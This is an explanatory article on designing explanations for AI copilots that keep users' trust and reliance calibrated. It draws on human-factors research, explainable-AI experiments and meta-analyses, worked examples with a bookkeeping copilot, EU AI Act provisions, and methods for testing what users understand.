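# Designing explanations for AI copilots: matching the user's understanding and keeping trust calibrated

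## What calibrated trust in an AI copilot means

An AI copilot is an assistant that advises or acts within a task for which a person remains responsible. Programmers, doctors, lawyers and office workers use copilots. Because a copilot is sometimes wrong and the person answers for the result, the person has to judge each time whether to follow it. Designers add explanations to help with that judgement. Research on how to design them comes partly from human-factors engineering, where researchers have spent decades studying people who operate automated aircraft and industrial plants. The rest comes mostly from explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to make AI outputs understandable.

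The term "copilot" comes from aviation. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz (2023) defend the metaphor mainly for what it implies about responsibility. A co-pilot can monitor, suggest and take over tasks, but the pilot assigns those tasks, makes the critical decisions and answers for the flight. Keeping a human in charge settles who is accountable, but Sellen and Horvitz don't claim that it always gives the best result. On some predictive and diagnostic tasks, the machine alone is more accurate.

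An everyday case will make the terms concrete. A bookkeeper uses accounting software with a copilot. An invoice arrives, the copilot proposes a tax category, and she accepts it or picks another. Beside the category the software prints a line such as "installation work at a business address". That line is an explanation, meaning anything the copilot shows beyond its answer to help the user understand or judge that answer. A percentage, a highlighted word or a link to the tax rule would count too. After a few months she also has a mental model of the copilot, a working picture of how it behaves that she uses to predict it. Hers might be that it handles domestic invoices well and stumbles on foreign ones. (The copilot's own picture of what she knows is a mental model as well.)

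### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Most work on the subject takes its vocabulary from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that applied research on trust between people to machines. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that follows. They connect the two using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a bookkeeper who believes the copilot did well last month trusts it, so she intends to accept its proposals and then clicks "accept".

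People don't always rely on a copilot as much or as little as they trust it. A user may accept proposals she distrusts on the last day of the quarter because she has no time to check them. Another may trust the copilot and still overrule it because he trusts himself more. Self-confidence matters a good deal. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one.

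Later evidence supports distinguishing trust from dependence. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that, on average, the correlation between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it was quite low. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence did. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a 1994 study in which information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on whether they took its advice.

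A survey in which users report more trust after the explanations are redesigned is weak evidence of how they use the advice, and even weaker evidence of whether they use it correctly. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on AI advice and point out that users may rate a system highly simply because it agrees with them. Learning more requires comparing users' decisions before and after the advice, as measures such as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance do.

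### Misuse and disuse

People can rely on automation too much or too little, and the standard terms for these errors come from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, often caused by false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley added a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate functions without regard for human performance and leave the operator with whatever tasks remain.

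Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Disuse may get less attention than it deserves, partly because nobody investigates a mill that runs slightly worse than it could.

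Research on AI advice applies the same idea to single decisions. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. Among professionals, over-reliance often takes the form of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the evidence oneself.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

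Lee and See attribute misuse and disuse partly to a mismatch between people's trust in automation and what it can do. They use three properties to describe how well the two match.

A person's trust in automation is calibrated when it matches the automation's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, which tends to lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of them is distrust, which tends to lead to disuse.

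Resolution is how finely trust separates levels of capability. Suppose the copilot gets 93% of domestic invoices right and 50% of foreign ones. A bookkeeper whose trust barely moves between the two has poor resolution, even if her overall trust is about right.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a user trusts the copilot to read totals but doubts its handling of tax exemptions. With high temporal specificity, her trust drops in the week after the tax rules change and recovers once the vendor updates the software.

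People can calibrate their trust at least partly. In the process-control experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant error. People also kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. This should reassure designers who worry that admitting a copilot's weaknesses will drive users away.

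Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed the field and found that researchers still don't agree on a definition of appropriate trust. Here, calibrated trust means trust that matches what the copilot can do, and "resolution" is used as Lee and See define it.

### What trust rests on

A person can only match trust to capability with the right information, and Lee and See sort that information into three kinds.

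Performance is what the automation achieves, now and in the past. For the bookkeeper, this is the copilot's record on invoices like the one in front of her. Process is how the automation works and whether that method suits the situation. If the copilot classifies an invoice from the supplier's name alone, she has reason to doubt it whenever a supplier sells several kinds of goods. Purpose is what the designers built it for. A copilot made for small domestic firms may never have dealt much with import duties.

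Users infer one kind of information about a copilot from another. A run of good results suggests a sound method, and a clear statement of purpose suggests where good results will stop. Trust tends to be robust when it rests on several kinds of information, but can be volatile when it rests on only one. New users have no results to judge, so their trust may start from the copilot's purpose, which in practice they learn from the product description. If that description leads them to expect perfect automation, they may abandon the copilot when it makes mistakes.

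Lee and See first advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They also recommend showing past performance and how it depends on the situation, revealing intermediate results in a form operators can follow, and simplifying the algorithm where possible. They acknowledge that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice if people can judge it well enough to use it properly.

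### A worked example with 100 cases

Trust that is right on average is not enough. Suppose the bookkeeper has 100 awkward invoices, and the copilot is right on 80 of them. Working alone, she is right 70% of the time, both on the invoices the copilot gets right and on those it gets wrong. For each invoice, she either accepts the copilot's proposal, right or wrong, or rejects it and decides for herself.

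Suppose a user has 100 decisions to make. Her copilot is right 80% of the time, and she is right 70% of the time on her own. If she accepts every proposal, she makes 80 correct decisions. If she knows the copilot's accuracy and accepts 80% of its proposals at random, 64 of the 80 she accepts are right, as are 14 of the 20 she decides alone. Her total is 78, which is worse than accepting everything because each random rejection swaps an 80% chance of being right for a 70% chance. If she accepts exactly the 80 correct proposals and decides the other 20 alone, she gets 14 of those right too, for a total of 94.

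| What the bookkeeper does | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Right decisions made alone | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides everything alone | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Accepts 80, including all the wrong ones | 60 | 20 | 14 | 74 |
| Accepts 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 14 | 78 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts domestic, decides foreign alone | 65 | 5 | 21 | 86 |
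| Accepts exactly the right ones | 80 | 0 | 14 | 94 |

Three of these rows have an acceptance rate of 80%, equal to the copilot's accuracy, yet their totals range from 74 to 94. The range can be far wider. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) contains the same kind of calculation for tasks where overriding a right answer always produces a wrong one and overriding a wrong answer always produces a right one. If the AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, joint accuracy can fall anywhere between 33.3% and 100%. The range is widest when the rate of reliance equals the AI's accuracy.

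The row with 86 shows the benefit of a good mental model. Suppose 70 of the invoices are domestic, with 65 right proposals, and 30 are foreign, with 15 right. The bookkeeper should overrule the copilot when its chance of being right on the case at hand is below her own 70%, so she should overrule it on foreign invoices, where its chance is 50%. Knowing this about the copilot gives her six more correct decisions than accepting everything. To get from 86 towards 94, she needs explanations that vary from invoice to invoice and help her identify the five wrong domestic proposals and the 15 right foreign ones.

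An explanation that is equally persuasive whether the proposal is right or wrong can raise the random accepter from 78 to 80 by persuading her to accept everything. It would lower the bookkeeper with the good mental model from 86 to 80. In both cases, the bookkeeper's reported trust may well go up.

The example is optimistic in one respect, because people and machines often find the same cases hard. If the bookkeeper could solve only eight of the 20 invoices the copilot gets wrong, the ceiling would drop from 94 to 88.

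Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, provide a way to test whether the distinction matters with real users. They look at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and call the share in which the person goes with the AI the reliance level. R is the score of an ideal decision-maker who always picks the answer with the higher expected score. Rm is the score of the same decision-maker held to the real user's reliance level, and B is the real user's score. The difference R − Rm is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall, and Rm − B is the discrimination loss, which comes from accepting advice on the wrong cases. They divide both losses by the ideal decision-maker's gain over the better of human and AI alone, so that results from different tasks share a scale.

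Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which online participants answered questions from the American law-school entrance test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not significantly improved performance, and Bansal's team suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants relied on the AI more than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss. The main calculation inflates this loss because it in effect assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows the right answer to each question, but they report that the conclusion held under a more conservative estimate. They suggest designing explanations to help users distinguish the cases where the AI will succeed from those where it will fail, instead of adjusting overall trust.

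They also point out that a perfect reasoner who could see both the case and the AI's answer would learn nothing from an explanation computed from them. Such an explanation helps only because real users overlook things, so its value depends on what a particular user would otherwise have overlooked.

### From recited rules to fluent prose

AI systems have explained their advice for about as long as they have given it. In the 1970s researchers built MYCIN, a prototype expert system for diagnosing bacterial infections of the blood. Expert systems reason with rules written by hand, and MYCIN could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis, so a doctor could inspect them and disagree with one. Even then, an explanation could differ from the computation behind it. SOPHIE, a program that taught electronics troubleshooting, relied on a numerical circuit simulator but explained faults in qualitative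 terms that a student could follow.

Neural networks have no hand-written rules to show users. In the 1990s, researchers tried to extract rules from trained networks. In the 2010s, amid public concern about bias in criminal sentencing and credit decisions, methods that highlight the features behind an output spread. Saliency maps mark the parts of an image that most influenced the result. LIME approximates the model around a single case with a simpler one. SHAP credits each input with its average marginal contribution across all combinations of the other inputs. Such a method might highlight the word "installation" on the bookkeeper's screen. She would learn what drove the proposal, but would still need her own knowledge to judge whether that was a good reason. Guo and colleagues similarly criticize LIME and SHAP for describing the AI's decision rule without showing how its recommendations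 relate to the truth.

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, at any length, and respond to follow-up questions, which is very convenient for users. But a model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer. Sellen and Horvitz cite the tendency to produce plausible but sometimes false output as a reason to give renewed attention to trust in design. Older research supports the same concern, because it found that trust depends on presentation as well as capability. In one study reviewed by Lee and See, pilots became more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

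## Deciding what the explanation must let the user do

Language models have made explanations so easy to produce that a designer can add one without deciding what it is for. The decision matters because people use explanations for different purposes, and content that serves one purpose can be useless for another. Suppose the bookkeeper receives an invoice for fitting a boiler. The tax category depends on whether the building is a home or a business, and the copilot proposes the business category.

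To check this one answer, she needs the evidence that settles it, which here is the invoice address next to a company-register entry for a firm at that address. To learn where the copilot fails, she needs its track record on building work, because she can't learn much from one invoice. The explanation might also warn her that the copilot often makes mistakes when a shop has a flat above it.

A trainee who wants to learn the subject needs the tax rule and a note of what would have changed the answer, because the register entry would only help him settle the invoice.

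Users need different information when they have to take over control. Suppose the copilot posts invoices by itself and stops halfway through a batch on the day of a filing deadline. The bookkeeper needs to know which invoices it has posted, what it was about to do next and how much time she has. She can find out later why it chose a particular category for an invoice.

Two years later a tax inspector may ask her to justify the decision. She will need a record of the rule and the evidence as they stood on the day, and of who accepted the proposal. The software has to save this record at the time, but it doesn't need to show it to her then. The line "installation work at a business address" partly helps her check the proposal but helps very little with the other tasks.

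### Explanations that let the user check the answer

For advice on single decisions, *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. Its standard of success is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

A user who can't check an AI's answers can only accept or ignore them, so she ends up with either the AI's accuracy or her own. If she can check them easily, even a poor AI helps, because she can keep the right answers, discard the wrong ones and do the work herself only where the AI has failed. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels 10% of images correctly and a person who labels 80% correctly alone. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she reaches 82%, because she accepts the AI's correct 10% and gets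 80% of the remaining 90% right herself.

Some problems suit this division of labour because they are hard to solve and easy to check. Finding a path through a large maze takes much longer than checking one that someone has already drawn. Factual questions can work the same way. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can quickly check the answer. Highlighting helps much less when the AI has to judge whether a film review is positive. The AI might wrongly call a review positive and highlight its praise for the special effects, and the reader would still have to read to the end to discover that the reviewer hated the film.

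Most explanations in this research, like the film review example, describe which inputs influenced the AI. Fok and Weld see two ways this can go wrong. The user may accept a wrong answer because the AI gives a believable reason for it. Or the AI may give a bad reason for a right answer, and the user then either rejects the answer or has to solve the problem from scratch.

Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanation did not allow checking, and the human-AI team did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In five, the explanation did allow checking, and the team outperformed both. In the other three, the team also outperformed both, but it did so even without an explanation, when the person saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score. The results fit the argument suspiciously well. Fok and Weld themselves decided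 which explanations allowed checking, presumably knowing how each experiment had turned out, so the table illustrates their argument but is a weak test of it.

The argument also has a gap, because users can make better decisions without verifying any answers. The bookkeeper who accepted domestic proposals and overruled foreign ones went from 80 correct decisions to 86 this way. Fok and Weld allow for this, citing photographers who know that automatic exposure errs in snow and override it there. But they credit the user's experience with the tool, and doubt that explaining the individual case adds much to it.

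Fok and Weld also object to calling reliance appropriate only when the advice turns out to be right. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. When the AI errs, she was wrong to follow it under the usual definition. They would judge her by who was more likely to be right, given what she knew. That seems fairer to her, but a designer comparing two explanations over hundreds of cases still has to count the outcomes.

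### What a check costs

People often accept wrong advice even when the explanation beside it would have exposed the error. Researchers have tended to blame cognitive bias. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that it is largely a choice: checking takes effort, and people make the effort when it looks worthwhile. A simplified version of their account says that a user will check when

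p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the copilot is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal it, L the cost of letting the error through and c the cost of checking. Suppose a wrong tax category takes 30 minutes to put right later, and a check always catches it. On foreign invoices, where the copilot is wrong half the time, a check is worth up to 15 minutes. On domestic ones, where it is wrong on five in 70, a check is worth about two. So as a copilot improves, its explanations have to become quicker to check, or sensible users will stop reading them.

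Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea on 731 online workers in five studies. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people got alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route crossed a wall. The researchers counted how often people accepted wrong suggestions.

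In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares. In 50 by 50 mazes, it reduced over-reliance by 1.74 on the statistical model's scale (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). This is expected if over-reliance depends on the effort of checking the AI, because tracing its route saves hardly any work in a small maze.

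In the second study, 170 new participants got the same routes as written directions ("left, up, right, up"). They accepted more wrong suggestions than people with highlights in both the medium and the hard mazes, and about as many as people with no explanation. The directions contained all the correct information, but using it took too much work.

A third, exploratory study made the errors as obvious as possible by colouring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to 0%, though only 15 people saw this version. The explanation is also slightly strange, since a program that can colour the illegal part of a route could have rejected the route.

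The last two studies used money. In one, 114 people could earn either 1 cent or 50 cents for solving a maze correctly, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. In the other, 76 people could give up part of their pay, up to 100 credits, for an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for highlights in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions.

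Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, criticise the maze work for measuring only over-reliance, since a user who rejected all advice would score perfectly. Highlights also raised overall accuracy in the hard mazes, which weakens this criticism. A more serious problem is that every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong explanation, which real systems don't guarantee. In an experiment with 274 people, Casolin and colleagues compared explanations based on input features, on similar examples and on both. None improved any form of reliance over plain advice. Explanations that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the AI easier to interpret.

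In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (Stanford HAI, 2023), Vasconcelos said that developers have few explanation techniques that take much less work to check than the task itself, and that "maybe we need to build some."

### What an explanation is worth

A designer who knows what decision the user faces can put a number on an explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value it by how much it improves the decisions people make:

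value = E[u(a₁, s)] − E[u(a₀, s)]

Here s is the true state of affairs, a₁ is the user's choice with the explanation, and a₀ is her choice without it. The function u scores a choice against the truth, and E is the average over many cases. The user sees the copilot's answer in both conditions, so the difference in average score measures the effect of the explanation alone.

Their example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it was needless. Not doing one scores a fixed amount between 0 and 1, whether or not the patient has the disease, because nobody then finds out. That amount expresses the stakes, since a lower amount means the doctor should accept more needless biopsies for each case of disease found.

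In a hypothetical example, 40 of 100 patients have the disease. One explanation helps the doctor choose the right patients to biopsy, while another makes her more willing to follow the copilot whenever it recommends a biopsy.

| What the doctor sees | Biopsies | Diseases found | Total score if no biopsy scores 0.5 | Total score if no biopsy scores 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 40 | 30 | 60 | 42 |
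| Advice and the discriminating explanation | 40 | 33 | 63 | 45 |
| Advice and the persuasive explanation | 50 | 35 | 60 | 45 |

With the fixed score at 0.5, the discriminating explanation is worth 0.03 per patient (63 minus 60, divided by 100). The persuasive one is worth nothing, because its five extra needless biopsies cancel out the five extra diseases it uncovers. At 0.2 the two are equally good. So we can't say which explanation is better until we decide how bad a missed disease is compared with a needless biopsy.

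Guo, Ustun and Hullman also recommend estimating the most that any explanation could achieve before building one. They compare the scores of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the information about each case and one who knows only how common the disease is. If the gap between the two scores were close to zero, no explanation could help. Using records and chest X-rays from a large hospital dataset, with the fixed score at 0.5, they estimated the gap at about 0.12 per patient, roughly a quarter of the score without case information. They then examined how much LIME, SHAP and two kinds of example-based explanation conveyed about the disease by themselves. The examples conveyed more than LIME and SHAP did, but all four conveyed much less than the full case information, so the doctor would still have to get most of the information from the case.

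*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports results for 76 dermatologists. With AI advice alone, their average balanced accuracy was 79.9%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless cases they cleared. Adding explanations raised it by 2.8 percentage points to 82.7%, but while 34 of the dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

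Many experiments can't produce such a figure because they introduce the advice and the explanation at the same time. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) avoids this problem by revealing the prediction and the explanation in separate stages to show which one changed the decision.

### What explanations have added on average

Early experiments often paired people with an AI much more accurate than they were, so an explanation could raise scores just by making people accept more advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), whose law-school test results Guo and colleagues reanalysed, instead used an AI about as accurate as its participants. Explanations led people to accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong, and helped no more than showing the AI's confidence did.

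*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments with 370 effect sizes, by MIT Sloan's count. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Providing AI explanations made no reliable difference.

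Beating the better partner is a demanding standard. A designer whose product already gives advice can ask the narrower question of what an explanation adds. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, answered this for classification tasks with a meta-analysis of 27 articles. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of advice without explanations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, based on 7,706 participants). A gain of 0.09 would move an average user to about the 54th percentile of people who got advice without explanations.

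Even 0.09 may be too high. The gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies that Haag rated at low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those at high risk. Excluding the high-risk studies lowers the overall gain to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero. Haag found no significant difference between explanations based on features, examples and counterfactuals (which show what change in the input would have changed the output). This fits the maze results, where the same route helped or failed depending on the size of the maze and the format. Designers shouldn't expect to solve the problem just by picking the right technique.

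Medical reviews disagree with each other more. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, also from 2026, reports better diagnosis in 23 of 34 studies. But many of those studies compared doctors before and after they got any AI help, so the improvement they measured includes the effect of the AI's advice as well as the explanation. The first count is therefore more useful to a designer.

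Explanations written by language models have so far done little to improve people's decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), an exploratory analysis showed that explanations made people rely on the AI more, mostly when it was wrong, and accuracy stayed about the same. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers whether a person or an AI had written a text. With ordinary language-model explanations, the volunteers were 51.3% accurate, barely better than chance. Explanations from a model trained on human decisions helped more.

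### Uses that go beyond checking

These averages mostly concern people checking one answer at a time. Haag excluded experiments that showed participants the explanation only after they finished a task, to help them learn for the next one. Fok and Weld also set aside learning, auditing and legal duties. They concede that faithful explanations may help a user understand an AI's abilities over time, and that people might learn new patterns from an AI that outperforms them.

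The best evidence that learning matters comes from a reanalysis of Vaccaro's data. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) found that only ten of the 74 studies told participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice or feedback, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

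Berger and colleagues then measured how much better or worse the team did than its better member. With explanations but no feedback, teams did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but the interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

One reading is that an explanation gives the user something to learn from. A bookkeeper who later hears which proposals were wrong may notice that the copilot is nearly always right when it cites the company register and often wrong when it cites the supplier's name. She can then use the explanation to judge how likely each new proposal is to be right, even if she doesn't verify it. This would be an exception to Fok and Weld's argument, but the evidence is thin. Only 24 effect sizes come from studies that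 combined explanations with feedback, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them could account for the result. In real work, feedback can also come too late to learn from. If the bookkeeper hears of an error only at the next audit, she may no longer remember the copilot's explanation.

The verification argument applies even less to handovers, because a copilot that stops in the middle of a task may have no answer for the user to verify. She needs to know the state of the work and how long she has before something goes wrong, and reading an explanation that would be ideal for checking an answer may use up that time. Experiments that ask people to classify cases one by one can't show whether an explanation helps in a handover.

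An explanation meant to justify a decision has to be faithful to how the AI reached it. If a rejected loan applicant is given a plausible but invented reason, he will contest something that didn't decide his case. Fok and Weld point out that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful for a single decision, as long as the user can check the answer with it. If the register entry proves that the building is a business, the bookkeeper can file the invoice whatever the copilot relied on.

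### Purposes set by law

Sometimes the law settles what an explanation is for. Three articles of the EU AI Act matter most. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and overrule or stop the system. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision.

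The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment of 8 July 2026, postponed the application of Articles 13 and 14. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under safety law, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

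It is unclear whether anyone can enforce the right in Article 86 before December 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the new high-risk dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have kept its original date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems from Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems are in the postponed sections.

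In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) argues that the Act gives patients a legal basis for asking about AI-driven recommendations. That basis may be limited, since much diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, and Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk for that reason alone. The safeguards in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, cover decisions based solely on automated processing, so a patient's claim to an explanation may also be weaker when a doctor makes the final decision.

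Ankolekar also notes that neither law defines a meaningful explanation. She suggests judging one by whether the patient can afterwards say what the system recommended, how confident it was, what its main limitations are and what the alternatives are. This is a much better test than whether the hospital handed over a document, and a designer can run it before release.

In the US, whether the Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device can depend partly on whether the software explains its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise clinicians. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. This is close to Fok and Weld's idea of verification, although a clinician can review the basis for an answer and still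 be unable to tell whether the answer is right. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify, however well they explain their output.

In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency separates explanations by who needs them. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need enough information to examine how a system behaved, and they can study it after the flight. For the crew, the agency also asks for the right level of detail at the right time, since a pilot who has seconds to take over can't use the log an investigator would study.

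## Finding out what the user already understands

An explanation helps only if it tells the user something they would otherwise have missed, so designers need to find out what users already know. A user may know a lot or a little about each of three things: the subject, the copilot's strengths and faults, and the case at hand. For example, a bookkeeper with 20 years' experience who is in her first week with the copilot knows the tax rules for building work but not where the copilot goes wrong. She may also know that a particular shop has a flat above it, if she has dealt with that customer before. The vendor's support engineer may be able to list the copilot's usual mistakes but not know how to tax a boiler.

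Labelling the bookkeeper an expert would hide how little she knows about the copilot.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. So randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the inputs were renamed a and b. An experienced programmer could work out the correct range in seconds, but would be unlikely to guess that the model's answer depends on what the inputs are called.

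### The illusion of explanatory depth

The easiest way to find out what a user understands is to ask, and many studies of explanations do this. The answers are unreliable because people overestimate how well they can explain how things work. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They then gave themselves lower ratings than before. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge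 of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises three proposed reasons why people overestimate how well they understand things. People who can name the parts of a system tend to assume they know how the parts work together. They also find it hard to tell when an explanation is complete, whereas they know at once whether they can name a capital city. And most people rarely practise explaining complicated things.

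Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in users of AI explanations, with 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 online workers. Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default, in a table that used SHAP values to shade the details behind each prediction. They felt they understood the system less well after the researchers tested their understanding. One likely reason is that the shading treats each detail separately, but the details interact in the underlying model. The same detail can matter a lot for one applicant and hardly at all for another, so a few shaded rows can suggest a general rule that doesn't exist.

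The wording of a questionnaire can make it harder to find out what users understand. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A bookkeeper who knows how to use a copilot may sincerely agree that she understands how it works, even if she doesn't know how it produces its answers.

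Ratings can also lead a designer to choose the wrong explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), the explanations that participants found easier to understand were those where people did well on questions about what the explanation stated but badly on questions about what it left out. By contrast, the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) cites a study in which explanations of a model with visible workings improved people's tested understanding without significantly changing how much they felt they understood.

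Expertise doesn't protect people from the illusion. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) reports that people with expertise were more confident that they could explain things, and were surprised by the limits of their understanding when they tried. More educated people generally judged their own understanding accurately, but not on topics close to what they had studied. A copilot might add to the problem, since *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

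### Testing what users can do

A designer can learn more by giving users a task. For example, to find out what a bookkeeper knows about the copilot, the designer can show her an invoice without the copilot's proposal and ask her to predict it.

He has to choose the question carefully. Suppose he uses the 100 invoices from the earlier example, where the copilot was right on 65 of 70 domestic invoices and 15 of 30 foreign ones, and asks each time whether the proposal will be right. Someone who knows only that the copilot is usually right will say yes every time and score 80. Someone who knows that it gets only about half of foreign invoices right will also score about 80, because she still can't tell which foreign proposals are wrong. A better question is how many of ten similar invoices the copilot would get right, because the first person will say eight every time, while the second will say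 nine for domestic invoices and five for foreign ones.

Prediction questions cover only what the designer thought to ask. To find beliefs he hasn't thought of, he can ask the user to explain the copilot as if to a new colleague, for example by describing when to accept its proposals. She may say that it looks up every supplier in the company register when it never uses the register. He should assess what she says and ignore any drop in her confidence. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining an unrelated topic also makes people less confident in their understanding, so a drop in confidence doesn't show which topic she has misunderstood.

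Correcting the bookkeeper may not be enough. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, describes "knowledge shields", arguments that learners use to protect an oversimplified belief. If the designer shows her an error, she might decide that the register was out of date. The designer can then give her an invoice for which her theory predicts the wrong proposal, and see whether she has changed her mind.

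In a think-aloud session, a user works through real invoices and says what she is looking at and what she makes of it. This shows how she reaches her decisions, and it can reveal that she accepts the right proposals for a bad reason, such as the length of the explanation. The method is slow, and she may check more carefully than usual with an observer beside her.

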